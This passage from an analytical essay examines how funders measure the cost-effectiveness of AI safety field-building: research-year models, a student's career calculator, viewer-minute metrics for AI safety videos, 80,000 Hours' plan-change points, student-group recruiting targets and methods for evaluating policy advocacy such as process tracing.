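Before rounding, the stipends score 340 and the scientist 168. If the stipends change half as many careers as the modellers assumed, their score falls to 170, about the same as the scientist's. At 40 per cent of the assumed effect, it falls to 136, and funding the scientist looks better. Errors of this size are likely, since the before-and-after count for the 2022 alignment course overstated its effect by much more.

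If there is an even chance that the scientist would have worked on trojans without the grant, the grant's assumed effect halves. The baseline then falls to 84 QARYs per million dollars, below the university group's 140, so the ranking of these two also reverses.

The discount rate matters most when one programme produces results much sooner than another. Suppose $100,000 can buy either 10 QARYs this year or 30 undiscounted QARYs eight years from now.

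| Annual discount | Value of research now | Value of research in eight years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 12.9 |
| 20% | 10 | 5.0 |
| 30% | 10 | 1.7 |

The two are equal at a discount rate of about 13 per cent, so a funder should pay for the later research at a rate of 10 per cent but not at 20 per cent. The published results contain a similar reversal. Before adjustments for productivity, people leaving AI and discounting, the four student programmes score between 340 and 18,000 QARYs per million dollars, while the scientist would score 200. After the adjustments, only the stipends score higher than the scientist. Among the student programmes, the university group ranks first at very high discount rates and joint last at very low ones, because it includes PhD students who will do their research soon.

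Relevance is the least certain input. The modellers say that switching between two plausible views of which research matters could change the estimated final benefit a thousandfold. For example, the center considers some subjects 100 times as relevant as adversarial robustness. A programme that gives each participant a 10 per cent chance of moving from irrelevant work to one of these subjects scores the same as a programme that gives each a 1 per cent chance of moving to a subject considered 1,000 times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Tracking participants could show how likely they are to move, but not how relevant the new subject is.

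The modellers also tried large changes to less contentious inputs, such as job prospects and fixed costs, and called the results "surprisingly stable". They were judging stability on a logarithmic scale, and most of the changes moved cost-effectiveness by less than a factor of about three. Changes of that size are unlikely to reverse the ranking of stipends and Atlas, which differ by a factor of 70, but they could reverse the ranking of stipends and the scientist, which differ by a factor of two.

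### A calculator for one career

In 2026 a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania used similar reasoning to decide between doing AI safety research and starting a company to give away the profits. The student's calculator converts the value of a research career into an equivalent donation to charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates global health programmes.

It counts each of a researcher's first two years as 0.30 of an average researcher's year, the third and fourth as 0.70, and later ones as 0.80. The 0.30 comes from a study of Norwegian universities published in 1989, in which the less productive half of researchers produced about 15 per cent of the output, or 0.30 of the average each. The student assumed that new graduates would fall in that half. The center's models discount later years gradually, but the calculator simply ends the career when artificial general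 intelligence arrives. On the default forecast, someone who graduates in May 2029 has 3.6 working years, which are worth

$$2 \times 0.30 + 1.6 \times 0.70 = 1.72$$

average years.

The calculator then adjusts for replaceability, the chance that someone equally good would have filled the same job. By default it credits the researcher with 30 per cent of the work, which leaves about half a year. The student called the 30 per cent a judgement and could find no measurement of it. The student argued that researchers aren't fully replaceable because applications to MATS were growing 1.8-fold a year while the number of working researchers grew only 1.25-fold. But those figures could equally mean that more people are competing for each job, which would make each researcher easier to replace.

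The career is worth $13.6 million with the other default inputs, which include a 0.75 per cent chance of AI catastrophe and a 5 per cent cut in that risk for each doubling of the field's total research. To match it, the student would have to give GiveWell's charities an average of $5.1 million a year. Replaceability is a multiplier, so reducing it from 30 per cent to 3 per cent would reduce the annual figure to about $0.5 million.

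A commenter objected that the calculator leaves out possible harm from safety research. The student suggested a 90 per cent chance that doubling the field cuts the risk by 10 per cent and a 10 per cent chance that it raises the risk by the same amount. The expected cut would then be 8 per cent. If the two chances were equal, it would be zero, and the weights for early and late years would make no difference. The center's published examples also leave out possible harm, because the lowest relevance they give to any research is zero.

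### Minutes of attention

Views of AI safety videos are easier to count than career changes because YouTube publishes them. Sempere made an early estimate of their cost in his review of the Long-Term Future Fund, putting Robert Miles's videos at about 7 cents a view. He raised this to perhaps 30 cents to allow for Miles's other income and still thought it cheap, but he did not estimate what a view was worth.

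Austin Chen of Manifund and Marcus Abramovitch, who recommends grants there, tried to include that value. Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), defined a quality-adjusted viewer minute as

$$\text{views} \times \text{length} \times \text{share watched} \times Q_a \times Q_f \times Q_m$$

and divided the total by the cost of the videos, including unpaid time. The audience weight, $Q_a$, is 1 for a person chosen at random from the whole world and rises with influence, resources and talent. The fidelity weight, $Q_f$, compares how well a minute gets an important message across with an average minute of Miles's videos. The last weight, $Q_m$, runs from −1 to 1 and depends on how closely the message matches the evaluator's own values.

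Abramovitch set the weights after watching many of the videos and talking to Chen. He also asked about 50 people to name makers of AI safety videos. Nearly all mentioned Miles first, and three said they worked in the field because of him, so Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a weight of 12. Rational Animations, a channel of animated explainers, got 4. Abramovitch had met about 46 of the 50 people at a regular social event or at Mox, a shared workspace in San Francisco, and he accepted that this biased the sample.

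Good channels produced roughly 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Chen and Abramovitch calculated that a Super Bowl advertisement would produce about 24 per dollar, and that paying people the world's average wage to watch would produce 10 unadjusted minutes per dollar. The best results came from two channels that earned money, AI Species and Cognitive Revolution, and from well-made videos of 5 to 30 minutes. Long podcasts and very short clips did worse.

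Several video makers disputed the figures they were given in the forum discussion of *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers*. Michaël Trazzi, who posts interview clips on TikTok, calculated that his figure should be 389 minutes per dollar instead of 18. The evaluators had underestimated his viewing time about tenfold, and he thought they had counted $24,000 in costs when he had spent $8,000. Abramovitch replied that unpaid weeks of work also count as a cost and that the right figure was $26,000. Using that cost and his actual viewing time, Trazzi calculated 160 minutes per dollar before any quality weights.

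The weights then make a tenfold difference. Abramovitch's combined weight for the TikTok clips was 0.1, which would reduce 160 minutes to 16, while Trazzi's weight of about 1 would leave the total at 160. Trazzi had at first rated the fidelity of his clips at 0.9, but halved it after another commenter objected and he saw how the other channels had been scored.

The estimates for Miles were just as uncertain. The original figures of 31.6 million viewer minutes and $1 million give 32 minutes per dollar. Miles replied that his own channel had 46 million minutes and that his videos on another channel, Computerphile, added an estimated 97 million. He also believed, based on an AI research tool, that he had received only about $300,000 in grants. His figures give 479 minutes per dollar. Chen pointed out that the $1 million was meant to include the income Miles gave up. Using that cost with Miles's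 viewing figures gives 144 minutes per dollar. All three results exclude the weight of 12 for his audience.

The choice of unit also changed the ranking. Michael Dickens argued that the hundredth minute someone watches matters far less than the first, and ranked the same channels by views per dollar. Trazzi's TikTok clips came top with 217 views per dollar, while the next best channel had 36 and Miles had 7. Abramovitch answered that hardly anyone acts on a clip of under a minute. But he also said he might prefer 100 million people watching for two minutes to 4 million watching for an hour, although the second option adds up to more minutes. This suggests that he too values later minutes somewhat less, which his formula does not account for.

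If the aim is to make people act, a funder could count actions. Trazzi described a video by the channel Siliconversations that urged viewers to email their representatives about AI and led to about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views, a rate of 2.5 per cent. A collaboration between Rational Animations and the same campaign group had a much larger audience but produced fewer emails. Emails are closer to an outcome than minutes watched, but counting them would give no credit to a video that leads someone to change career three years later.

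Mox advertised a three-month fellowship for 20 video makers by saying that each dollar invested in AI safety videos yields about 120 viewer minutes. That figure is an average for existing channels. As one commenter pointed out, judging video-making as a whole requires counting the channels that failed, and many of the fellows' channels may fail too.

### Where the models help

These models are most useful for comparing two versions of the same thing, because the contentious weights then mostly cancel. In the center's model of the NeurIPS workshop, for example, cutting $75,000 of prize money would reduce the cost from $110,000 to $35,000 and the benefit from 360 to 250 QARYs. That $75,000 therefore buys 110 QARYs, or about 1,500 per million dollars, compared with 3,300 for the workshop as a whole. An organiser who disagrees with the relevance weights can still conclude that the prizes are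 probably too large. The result depends on how many people would enter for smaller prizes, which the modellers partly guessed, but organisers could test that by offering less next year.

Comparing different kinds of work requires an exchange rate. The QARY gives no value to the work of a lobbyist or a politician, and a viewer minute has no fixed value in research. Suppose a video channel produces 200 million quality-adjusted viewer minutes per million dollars. If a funder thinks 10,000 of those minutes are worth one QARY, the channel produces 20,000 QARYs per million dollars, more than anything in the center's table except the social. If one QARY is worth a million minutes, the channel produces 200, about the same as funding the scientist. Nobody has evidence for either rate. Chen said he was more confident in the relative rankings of the channels than in what one of their units was worth,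 and suggested asking grantmakers what they would pay for it. Their answers would be useful evidence of what grantmakers believe, but not of whether they are right.

The models also help funders decide what to find out next. The center's modellers recognised that asking organisers was a poor way to estimate an input as important as a programme's effect on participants' research. They recommended comparing participants' research before and after the programme with that of a control group. A funder choosing between the stipends and the scientist would learn more from that comparison than from refining any of the cost estimates.

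## How measured outputs change organisations

Organisations that report placements, papers or viewer minutes to a funder may start to manage their own staff by the same numbers. People who favour this expect it to improve an organisation's culture by helping colleagues settle disputes, decide whom to hire and promote, and admit failures sooner. But it could also lead staff to neglect whatever isn't measured.

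### What testable work should improve

A product that outsiders can test gives colleagues a way to settle arguments. If two members of an evaluation team disagree about whether a method detects deception, they can run it on cases that neither has seen, and the junior member can win. In a group that produces only opinions, the person with higher standing is more likely to win.

But a test can't settle a dispute about what to test. In a public argument about MATS, Ryan Kidd claimed that its standard had risen with every cohort for four years. He pointed out that its acceptance rate had fallen from 33 per cent in summer 2022 to 4.3 per cent in summer 2025, and said that mentors' ratings, job placements and programming scores had all improved. A critic replied that the typical fellow had obviously got worse, and that half the fellows couldn't say by the end of the programme why AI might threaten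 humanity's survival. Someone who was a fellow in both the fourth and eighth cohorts guessed that quality had slipped slightly, though the fourth had more very weak people.

Both sides could be right, because later fellows may be better programmers than earlier ones but know less about catastrophic risk. The acceptance rate doesn't show which side is right, since it falls whenever more people apply, whoever they are. The mentors' ratings are also weak evidence, because their average barely changed over the four cohorts in MATS's records. MATS could resolve part of the dispute by asking each new cohort to explain in writing how AI might cause a catastrophe, and having outsiders mark the answers without knowing which cohort wrote them.

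Measured work may also protect people who disagree with their managers. A research group that promotes people for results has less reason to promote them for sharing the director's views, and disagreement can make a group's collective estimate more accurate. The social scientist Scott Page expresses this as an identity. If $s_i$ is each member's estimate, $c$ is the average of the $n$ estimates and $\theta$ is the truth, then

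$$(c-\theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-c)^2$$

The squared error of a group's average estimate equals its members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. If an experiment will cost $100,000, two colleagues who guess $80,000 and $120,000 are each wrong by $20,000, but their average is exactly right. If both guess $120,000, each is still wrong by $20,000, and so is their average.

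Promoting people for measured work is a problem because managers can seldom count all the work that matters. Suppose one researcher finishes five papers a year alone. Another finishes three, and her advice lets four colleagues each finish one more than they otherwise would. She is responsible for seven papers, but a panel that counts papers will credit her with three. The engineer who maintains everyone's shared code may get no credit at all. This is the multitask problem within one organisation. It can get worse over time, because people promoted for easily counted work become the managers who decide what to count.

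*Our mistakes*, 80,000 Hours' public list of its errors up to early 2023, describes how staff used trial work to judge candidates because they thought interviews were more biased. They hoped that this and other changes would make the team more diverse, but the number of white men in the full-time core team rose from three in 2014 to seven in 2017. Trial work can only help to choose among the people who do it, and the team was too small for these numbers to show much either way.

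In 2020, after two unsuccessful searches for experienced office staff, 80,000 Hours looked instead for unusually capable people who were strongly aligned with its mission, and soon hired someone. So an organisation unusually committed to measurement still hired partly for agreement with its mission. Its motive was reasonable, because it wanted to give this person a lot of responsibility, and shared aims matter most when nobody can check the work closely.

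Newcomers may gain the most from public benchmarks. A student in a country with no AI safety groups can submit an entry, and her score doesn't depend on whom she knows. However, she needs time and computing power to do well, and an outsider has no equivalent of a MATS fellow's computing budget. Organisers and conceptual researchers have no benchmark to enter, so even talented ones will still need somebody to recommend them.

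Measuring outputs should also help organisations notice failures sooner, if they look at the right numbers. 80,000 Hours removed a newsletter sign-up box from its home page in April 2019 because staff thought it mainly attracted people who weren't very interested. Sign-ups fell by about 40 per cent. Staff had expected a large drop, but for about eight months they didn't check whether people who had signed up through the box read the emails. They then found that these subscribers opened the emails about as often as everyone else, and put the box back.

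The opposite mistake is to abandon a project because its early numbers look bad. A slow project and a failed one can look the same after six months, and staff who must report progress every month have reason to choose work that produces results quickly. 80,000 Hours had this problem with its main measure.

### The points system at 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours' *New definition of a significant plan change* divides the organisation's impact into the number of people who changed their career plans and the average value of a change. Staff counted the changes every month but estimated their value only every year or two, which kept the hardest judgements out of the monthly figure. They counted a change if the person said that 80,000 Hours had caused it and that it would increase their lifetime impact.

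Some plan changes mattered much more than others, so 80,000 Hours staff rated each one 0.1, 1 or 10 and added up the ratings. They called the total "impact-adjusted significant plan changes". These are the points in this table from *Annual review December 2017* (2017).

| Year to November | Plan changes | Rated 10 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 21 | 9 | 102 |
| 2014 | 75 | 11 | 168 |
| 2015 | 245 | 11 | 263 |
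| 2016 | 1,465 | 19 | 922 |
| 2017 | 1,410 | 50 | 1,205 |

About three-quarters of the extra points in 2016 came from changes rated 1, such as switching to a different graduate programme. The ratings helped staff see that the number of small changes was growing much faster than the number of large ones, and they decided to concentrate on getting people into the careers they considered most valuable.

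They then undermined that decision by setting a target of tripling the points in 2017. Changes rated 10 happened about two years after someone joined the newsletter, so work on large changes would earn few points that year, and most of the planned projects suited small changes. Staff also came to think that some changes rated 10 were worth about a hundred times as much as those rated 1. They dropped the target halfway through the year, when they were on course to miss it. They judged that planning the measure better would have made them more effective for several months, because they would have moved sooner from general career advice to specialist articles.

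Instead, they aimed for 40 changes rated 10 and recorded 50. They also stopped giving workshops, because one-on-one advice earned more points per hour. The narrower target seems to have suited their goal much better. Still, in two months they recorded 11 and 13 large changes, compared with a more usual 7, partly because they had tried harder to find them. Without that effort, the year's total would probably have been close to 40. They also estimated that 30 per cent of the people who made large changes hadn't yet passed any milestone. Most of these people had applied to a graduate programme but had no offer.

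Staff later added ratings of 100 and 1,000. On the old scale, points grew by 31 per cent in 2017, but on the new scale they doubled to about 2,400, and one person rated 1,000 accounted for around two-fifths of the total. In its review of 2018, 80,000 Hours reported fewer points than in 2017 and missed its target of 2,200 by 487. The fall from 2017 depended on how staff treated one person's career, because points had grown by nearly a third if they left out the person rated 1,000.

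In 2019 Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at Coefficient Giving, followed up with some of the people behind the most highly rated changes and asked in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Some now gave it much less credit. She estimated that the 2018 evaluation had overstated its effect on these people by a factor of two. Staff at 80,000 Hours reviewed their own records and found that five changes once rated 100 or more no longer met the standard. 80,000 Hours calls this the most important mistake it discovered that year. Staff also admitted that their ratings had been inconsistent, that many donors hadn't found the points useful and that the points had often helped little in setting priorities.

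80,000 Hours spent about one full-time working year on two replacement measures. Staff wrote detailed case studies of the few career changes that they thought accounted for most of the value. For the rest, they counted people who met fixed criteria. 80,000 Hours (2020) recorded 11 changes of the first kind and 188 of the second. In a 2022 survey, 1,021 people said that 80,000 Hours had increased their impact, but only 266 of them had taken a different job or graduate course and thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that they wouldn't have done so otherwise. Staff considered 19 of those cases the most impressive.

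The case studies also produced a new unit, the discounted, impact-adjusted peak year. A reader commenting on *80,000 Hours Nov 2020 annual review* explains that it is roughly the value of one year at the height of a promising person's career, adjusted for delay. It resembles the QARY and has similar weaknesses. The person who ran the evaluations later said that calculating it took hundreds of hours and that the results came years late. Raters also disagreed with one another and with their own earlier ratings. He preferred to weigh several kinds of evidence, including outside surveys and impressions of the organisation's published work.

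None of these units measured 80,000 Hours' effect on the culture of effective altruism, although the organisation was one of the main ways people joined the movement. In 2019 staff wrote that they had concentrated on plan changes and skill shortages and had given too little thought to that culture, which might matter more in the long run. This was partly because of the measure, but also because they believed other organisations were better placed to guide the movement and worried that focusing too much on the movement would make outsiders feel unwelcome.

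### Counting highly engaged members

Student groups in effective altruism had a cruder measure, the number of "highly engaged" members they produced. *University/city groups*, an outside guide, lists creating such people among the groups' key aims. The groups matter to AI safety because many respondents to Coefficient's 2023 survey named one as an important influence on their careers.

*Bad omens in current community building* argues that working towards this number drove away some of the people the movement most needed. The essay is by a student who had known about effective altruism for years but avoided the local group because it seemed to be trying too hard. Some organisers read from a script when introducing newcomers to the ideas, and some kept notes on their conversations in a contacts database without asking. One admitted that if a series of moves could turn a new undergraduate into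 an AI safety researcher, they would "kind of want to" play them.

On this account, the movement's strategists wanted a larger community that also reasoned well and stayed open to criticism. But new organisers, some of whom had known about effective altruism for less than a year, heard that they should increase the number of highly engaged members by the end of the year. In the essay's example, two students attend an introductory session. Alice has heard many persuasive strangers and challenges the assumptions, while Bob has no idea what to do with his life and is delighted to hear an answer. An organiser who needs another member will spend time on Bob and probably won't find out why Alice left.

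The process can compound because recruits become organisers. Suppose each organiser using a fast method brings in ten members a year, and two of the ten start using it too. One organiser in the first year becomes 3 in the second, 9 in the third and 27 in the fourth, when they bring in 270 people. A slower method that also starts at ten people a year but creates no new organisers still brings in ten in the fourth year. Most members will soon be people the fast method attracted, even if it discourages critics only slightly.

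The essay accepts that the measure makes more sense for AI safety, where one person who works on the problem may be worth more than a hundred machine-learning researchers who think it matters but won't change jobs. In government, a hundred sympathetic civil servants might do more than one committed member, but the committed member is easier to count.

*University EA groups need fixing* describes the same pressure from an organiser's side. Its author, a former president of the group at Columbia University, asked the participants in one introductory course which problem they thought was most pressing. Two said AI safety, two said global health and one said climate change. He encouraged the two who chose AI safety to apply for conferences and advanced courses, though neither had any background in AI, and didn't follow up with the other three. After a retreat for students from four universities,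 he felt he had failed because he hadn't convinced any of them, even though he knew that convincing people wasn't supposed to be the goal.

He doesn't say that anyone set him a target. One reply to his essay suggests that organisers drift towards counting new AI safety researchers because they are much easier to count than people who have thought carefully and reached their own conclusions. That is plausible, but an organiser who thinks AI could soon kill everyone will want recruits even if nobody counts them, so removing the measure might change less than its critics hope.

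The evidence also comes mainly from people who disliked the groups, and satisfied members have less reason to write essays. The former president suspected that he was overestimating how much organisers influence people's views. But other people who worked with student groups took the complaints seriously. James, of the Global Challenges Project, wrote a careful summary of the case against the measure in reply to *Bad omens*. *Potential pitfalls in university EA community building*, based on a talk to organisers in early 2023, warns that groups can put talented people off without noticing. By October 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism's *How do EA groups produce impact* was explaining to organisers why funders supported them, which might restore some of the reasoning that a number alone leaves out. A better check would be to have someone outside the group ask students who left after one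 session why they didn't return.

### Scientists with time to fail

The best evidence on short-termism comes from biomedical research. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared two ways of funding established scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, appoints scientists for five years and lets them change direction. Its first review is fairly lenient, and it gives money to those who lose their appointments so they can wind down their work. Grants from the US National Institutes of Health are shorter and pay for a project described in advance, and scientists with poor early results struggle to renew them.

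The study compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed in the mid-1990s with several hundred who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and mostly relied on NIH grants. Azoulay and his colleagues looked at how each group's output changed over time, and gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the institute's scientists.

The institute's scientists published an estimated 39 per cent more papers than they would have done otherwise, and 96 per cent more papers among the most cited 1 per cent. They also published 35 per cent more papers that were cited less than their least cited work from before their appointment. They changed subjects more, which suggests that they were exploring. A funder who judged them by their worst papers would have concluded that the freedom was doing harm.

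The institute did not choose its scientists at random, so its selectors may have spotted people who were about to do their best work. It also gave them money, prestige and time, and the study can't fully separate the effects of each. The results are still a good reason to wait longer before judging exploratory research, at least when the researchers have already proved themselves. They are a weaker argument against measuring results at all, since the institute eventually reviewed its scientists' work. An AI safety funder that expects transformative AI within three years can't copy a five-year appointment, but it could promise not to count first-year failures against researchers.

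### Feedback and status in AI safety

There doesn't seem to be any controlled comparison of culture in AI safety organisations. People in the field have strong opinions about it, but they draw on their own experience and often have something to gain.

Chen, of Manifund, thinks that many companies get more feedback from reality than research or community-building charities do, because customers won't pay for something they don't value. He was pleased when Effective Altruism Global, the movement's main conference, began to charge for tickets, since the price people will pay partly indicates what they get from it. He is right that it is harder to fool yourself about sales than about whether people enjoyed an event. But attendees pay for what they gain themselves, whereas funders care about the benefits to everyone else, and a student who would gain a great deal may not be able to afford a ticket.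 Habryka gave the example of AI 2027, a widely read scenario of how AI might develop, which he considered valuable but said had earned nothing.

Chen also suggested that MATS, BlueDot and 80,000 Hours could charge employers for each person they placed. Habryka objected that 80,000 Hours exists to tell people where they can do the most good, and that the best job might not carry the highest fee. Chen agreed that it would be bad if such organisations always sent people to frontier labs because the labs paid most. 80,000 Hours' old ratings were often wrong, but they were attempts to estimate impact. The fees would in effect replace them with weights that depended on employers' budgets.

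Habryka objects to people who want to direct work they haven't done. He told Chen that he had advised perhaps two dozen people not to start incubators, organisations that help others launch projects, usually because they had never produced anything valuable in the area. He thinks full-time grantmaking has a similar fault, and that Coefficient did better when its grantmakers also published research and ideas. His rule favours builders like himself, but funders can apply it easily and without a numerical measure, by asking to see what an applicant has made.

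Another field-builder similarly argues that people like him should have more at stake. He says those who design courses and career paths don't suffer when their advice is bad, so they are slow to correct it. Some people finished introductory courses expecting to become researchers, then found no next step open to them. He suggests that field-builders spend six months on strange research of their own, and that anyone planning an incubator first run an organisation for a year. He admits he is biased towards the groups he praises, which work on subjects close to his. First-hand experience should improve field-builders' judgement, but they still wouldn't bear the consequences of later mistakes. A funder could try to change that by tying their pay to graduates' careers, but would then face all the problems of measuring careers.

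Kidd argues that AI safety gives founders and programme builders less status than researchers and prolific writers, so talented builders leave and research organisations grow too slowly. This fits the worry that people earn status for whatever others can easily see, since anyone can read a paper but few people see the work that keeps a fellowship running. Kidd runs such a programme and acknowledged the conflict of interest.

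Several people disagreed. Some said that founders already had plenty of status, pointing to those who started the leading AI companies. Others thought that the best organisations came from people who had also written a lot and understood the problems well. One former recruiter, who worked at workshops between 2018 and 2020, recalled that his clearest effect on anyone there was to help persuade a participant to leave an unrelated job, after which the participant went to OpenAI to make its models more capable. Someone counting people who had moved into AI could have recorded this as a success. Giving more status to people who build organisations would therefore help only if those who award it can tell good programmes from bad ones, which they can't do by looking at an organisation's size.

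A funder could get better evidence by introducing output targets for some grantees a year before others, choosing the order at random, and surveying staff in both groups. The survey could ask how much time people spent helping colleagues, whether they had recently changed a manager's mind, and which projects they thought should have stopped. Someone outside the organisation, not its leaders, would have to collect the answers, including those of people who had left. One writer on AI safety workplaces complains that leaders treat a document about the organisation's values, or the existence of an anonymous feedback form, as proof that staff feel free to speak.

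## Judging advocacy and community work by merit-based criteria

An advocacy group can report how many meetings it held, which is largely up to its staff, or which laws passed, which depends largely on people outside the group. A community organiser can report how many people came, but not how many would have given up without somebody to talk to. Merit-based criteria are meant to help with work like this, but the people who apply them still need a way to find out what an applicant did.

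### Why advocacy resists counting

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Two days earlier, a compromise that kept a shorter ban had looked likely to pass. State attorneys general, child-safety campaigners, artists' groups and AI safety organisations had all opposed the ban, and each could reasonably tell its donors that it had helped. An evaluator who counted laws passed would give none of them credit, because their goal was to stop a provision from becoming law.

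Opponents also respond to advocacy. Suppose a campaign wins over ten legislators, and an alarmed AI company hires more lobbyists and wins back nine. The campaign's net gain is one legislator, which a much weaker campaign might have achieved without alarming anyone.

Because success is rare, a run of failures is only weak evidence that a group is bad at its job. Suppose a good group raises the yearly chance that an important bill passes from 5 to 10 per cent, while a poor one leaves it at 5. The chance of five years without a law is 59 per cent with the good group ($0.9^5$) and 77 per cent with the poor one ($0.95^5$). A funder who first thought the group equally likely to be good or poor should still give it a 43 per cent chance of being good after five years without a law. If at least one bill passes in that time, the funder should give it a 64 per cent chance.

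Advocacy groups have reasons to hide their role in legislation as well as to exaggerate it, since lawmakers may stop confiding in advocates who take credit for a clause. The Society for the Protection of Insects, a small volunteer group outside AI, said in response to *Society for the Protection of Insects review* that it keeps its policy work and litigation preparations confidential because sharing details would compromise them. This explanation is reasonable, but a group that had done very little could give the same one.

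### Judging the advocate over time

Because of these difficulties, the political scientist Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt, a writer on politics who had worked for a foundation, argued in *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011) that funders should evaluate advocates instead of single campaigns. An election or a scandal can defeat a well-run campaign, but the organisation can still use its ability to read a changing situation, drop a failing plan and get a hearing from people with power in the next one. Teles and Schmitt thought that evaluators needed trained judgement and a knowledge of politics more than a standard method. They also advised funders to spread their money across several efforts and judge the results together.

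An evaluator who followed this advice would talk to legislative staff, allies and opponents every year or so. She might ask a group for its biggest changes of plan in the past two years, then ask outsiders whether those changes were sensible and came early enough.

The weakness of this approach is that it relies on reputation again. People in politics know best those who have been around longest, and a quiet adviser may be known only to the aide she advises. A group's allies benefit when it gets money, and its rivals may want the same grant. In a small field, five favourable references can all be based on one person's opinion. One recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, explaining a decision about a lobbying group in Washington, admitted to not being an insider there and mostly deferring to people who were. The applicant couldn't tell who those people were or what they had seen.

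Reputation is a better guide when funders ask referees about particular events. A funder could ask "Who was most useful to you on this bill, and what did they do?" instead of "What do you think of this group?" The first question doesn't reveal which group the funder has in mind, and it requires the referee to describe something that another person can confirm. Coefficient's survey of career influences also had the first of these advantages.

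### Tracing one group's part in a law

Process tracing is a method from political science for working out what caused an outcome in a single case. The investigator lists the steps by which the supposed cause would have led to the outcome, looks for the evidence each step should have left, and does the same for rival explanations. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorted tests of an explanation into four types, according to how much a pass or a failure should change the investigator's mind.

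New York's RAISE Act is a good test case. It requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The state legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to a California law. The negotiators reduced the fines but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, whereas California generally allows 15 days. An advocacy group might claim that it persuaded the negotiators to keep the 72-hour deadline.

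| Test | Evidence to look for | If it is there | If it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The group publicly called for 72 hours during the talks | Claim slightly more likely | Claim slightly less likely |
| Hoop | The group's argument reached somebody who took part in the talks | Claim survives | Claim almost certainly false |
| Smoking gun | A negotiator's draft changes 15 days to 72 hours and cites the group's memo | Claim very likely true | Little changes |
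| Doubly decisive | Complete records of the talks show the group's argument changing the governor's position | Claim true | Claim false |

Funders will rarely get evidence of the last kind. The other three are realistic, but they are only useful if the investigator takes the rival explanations seriously. The legislature's version already had a 72-hour deadline, so the bill's sponsors may have refused to give it up. New York's financial regulator, which will house the state's new AI office, already requires financial companies to report cyber incidents within 72 hours, so officials may have preferred a period they knew. Other groups may have sent similar memos. A matching number is therefore poor evidence. An odd phrase or typo that appears first in the group's memo and then in the negotiators' draft would be much better evidence.

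Bayes' rule puts a number on how far a piece of evidence should move the investigator. Suppose she starts with a 20 per cent chance that the claim is true. An aide then tells her that the negotiators discussed the group's memo. She thinks she had a 60 per cent chance of hearing this if the claim is true and a 15 per cent chance if it is false, so the evidence is four times likelier if the claim is true. In odds,

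$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{evidence})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{evidence})} = 4 \times \frac{0.20}{0.80} = 1$$

Odds of one to one mean a probability of 50 per cent. If the aide had not remembered such a discussion, the probability would have fallen to about 11 per cent.

A second aide with the same recollection would raise the probability from 50 to 80 per cent, but only if the two recollections are independent. If the second aide heard the story from the first, or both heard it from the group, the probability should stay near 50 per cent. The 60 and the 15 are also the investigator's own judgements. The method makes disagreements about these numbers easy to find, but people still have to settle them. For example, somebody who thinks that aides often remember memos that made no difference might replace the 15 with 30, and would then get 33 per cent instead of 50 from the first recollection.

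A group could also give its funder a confidential note at the start of a legislative session, naming the clause it wants and the people it expects to persuade. The funder would then have a dated claim to check, and the group would find it harder to choose afterwards which results to count as successes.

### What published counts show

ControlAI, which campaigns for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, keeps a public count of the British lawmakers who support its campaign. By December 2025 it had counted more than 100, including members of both houses of Parliament and of the devolved legislatures.

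The number of politicians who sign a public statement is a better measure than most that advocates publish, because anyone can check the names and reporters can later quote the position each politician took. Meetings and press mentions are further from an outcome, and a group can increase both without changing anyone's mind.

Still, a backbencher risks little by signing, and in Britain ministers decide most of what the government puts before Parliament. Westminster alone has well over a thousand members, and the first to sign were probably among those already worried about AI. To estimate how persuasive ControlAI is, a funder would need to know how many lawmakers it approached and what they thought beforehand. The group reported in May 2025 that it had briefed more than 70, which is a useful start, but calculating a success rate also requires knowing how many of those lawmakers signed.

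A funder could also check whether signatories behave differently after signing. Suppose they asked an average of 2.5 parliamentary questions about AI risk in the year before they signed and 3 in the year after, while otherwise similar members asked 1 in both years. The estimated gain is half a question per signatory, rather than the difference of 2 between the groups after signing. Parliamentary records are public, so one researcher could probably do this for all the signatories in a few weeks. It would make sense to look at amendments and votes as well, since asking a question, like signing, takes little effort.

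### The dispute over rubrics and political experience

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for AI safety legislation until its money ran out in 2025. Five large funders had turned it down: Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy), Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. That year he argued that such funders favour research over advocacy because their own staff come from research and because they have no written scoring system that would make them check this preference. He had an interest in this conclusion, since he wanted money for an advocacy group and offered to resume the work if he got it. He had also seen more of these funders' decisions on advocacy than most of their critics.

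He estimated that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate. In the funders' public staff profiles, he found one person with definite expertise in political advocacy, five close calls, ten people with minor experience (such as internships) and 15 whose background was mainly in research. He counted each close call as half an advocate and half a researcher, and each person with minor experience as 15 per cent of an advocate. He also counted three of those with minor experience as half a researcher each. This gave the funders 5 advocates and 19 researchers, or nearly four researchers per advocate.

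The ratio depends on those weights. If all five close calls count as advocates, it falls to 2.2, and if they all count as researchers, it rises to 8.6. Researchers outnumber advocates either way, so his point about missing experience holds. It is harder to show that this lack of experience caused the funding pattern, because a funder with good reasons to prefer research would also hire people who understand it, and its staff list would look much the same.

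Green-Lowe bases his alternative on five years of running grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 counties. Judges used a published rubric. A rehousing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had pledged, 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance and 2 for helping them raise their incomes. Where numbers weren't available, independent judges scored detailed descriptions, and the organisers averaged and published the results. Under his proposal, a grantmaker who thought the total score misleading could overrule it, but would have to write down why.

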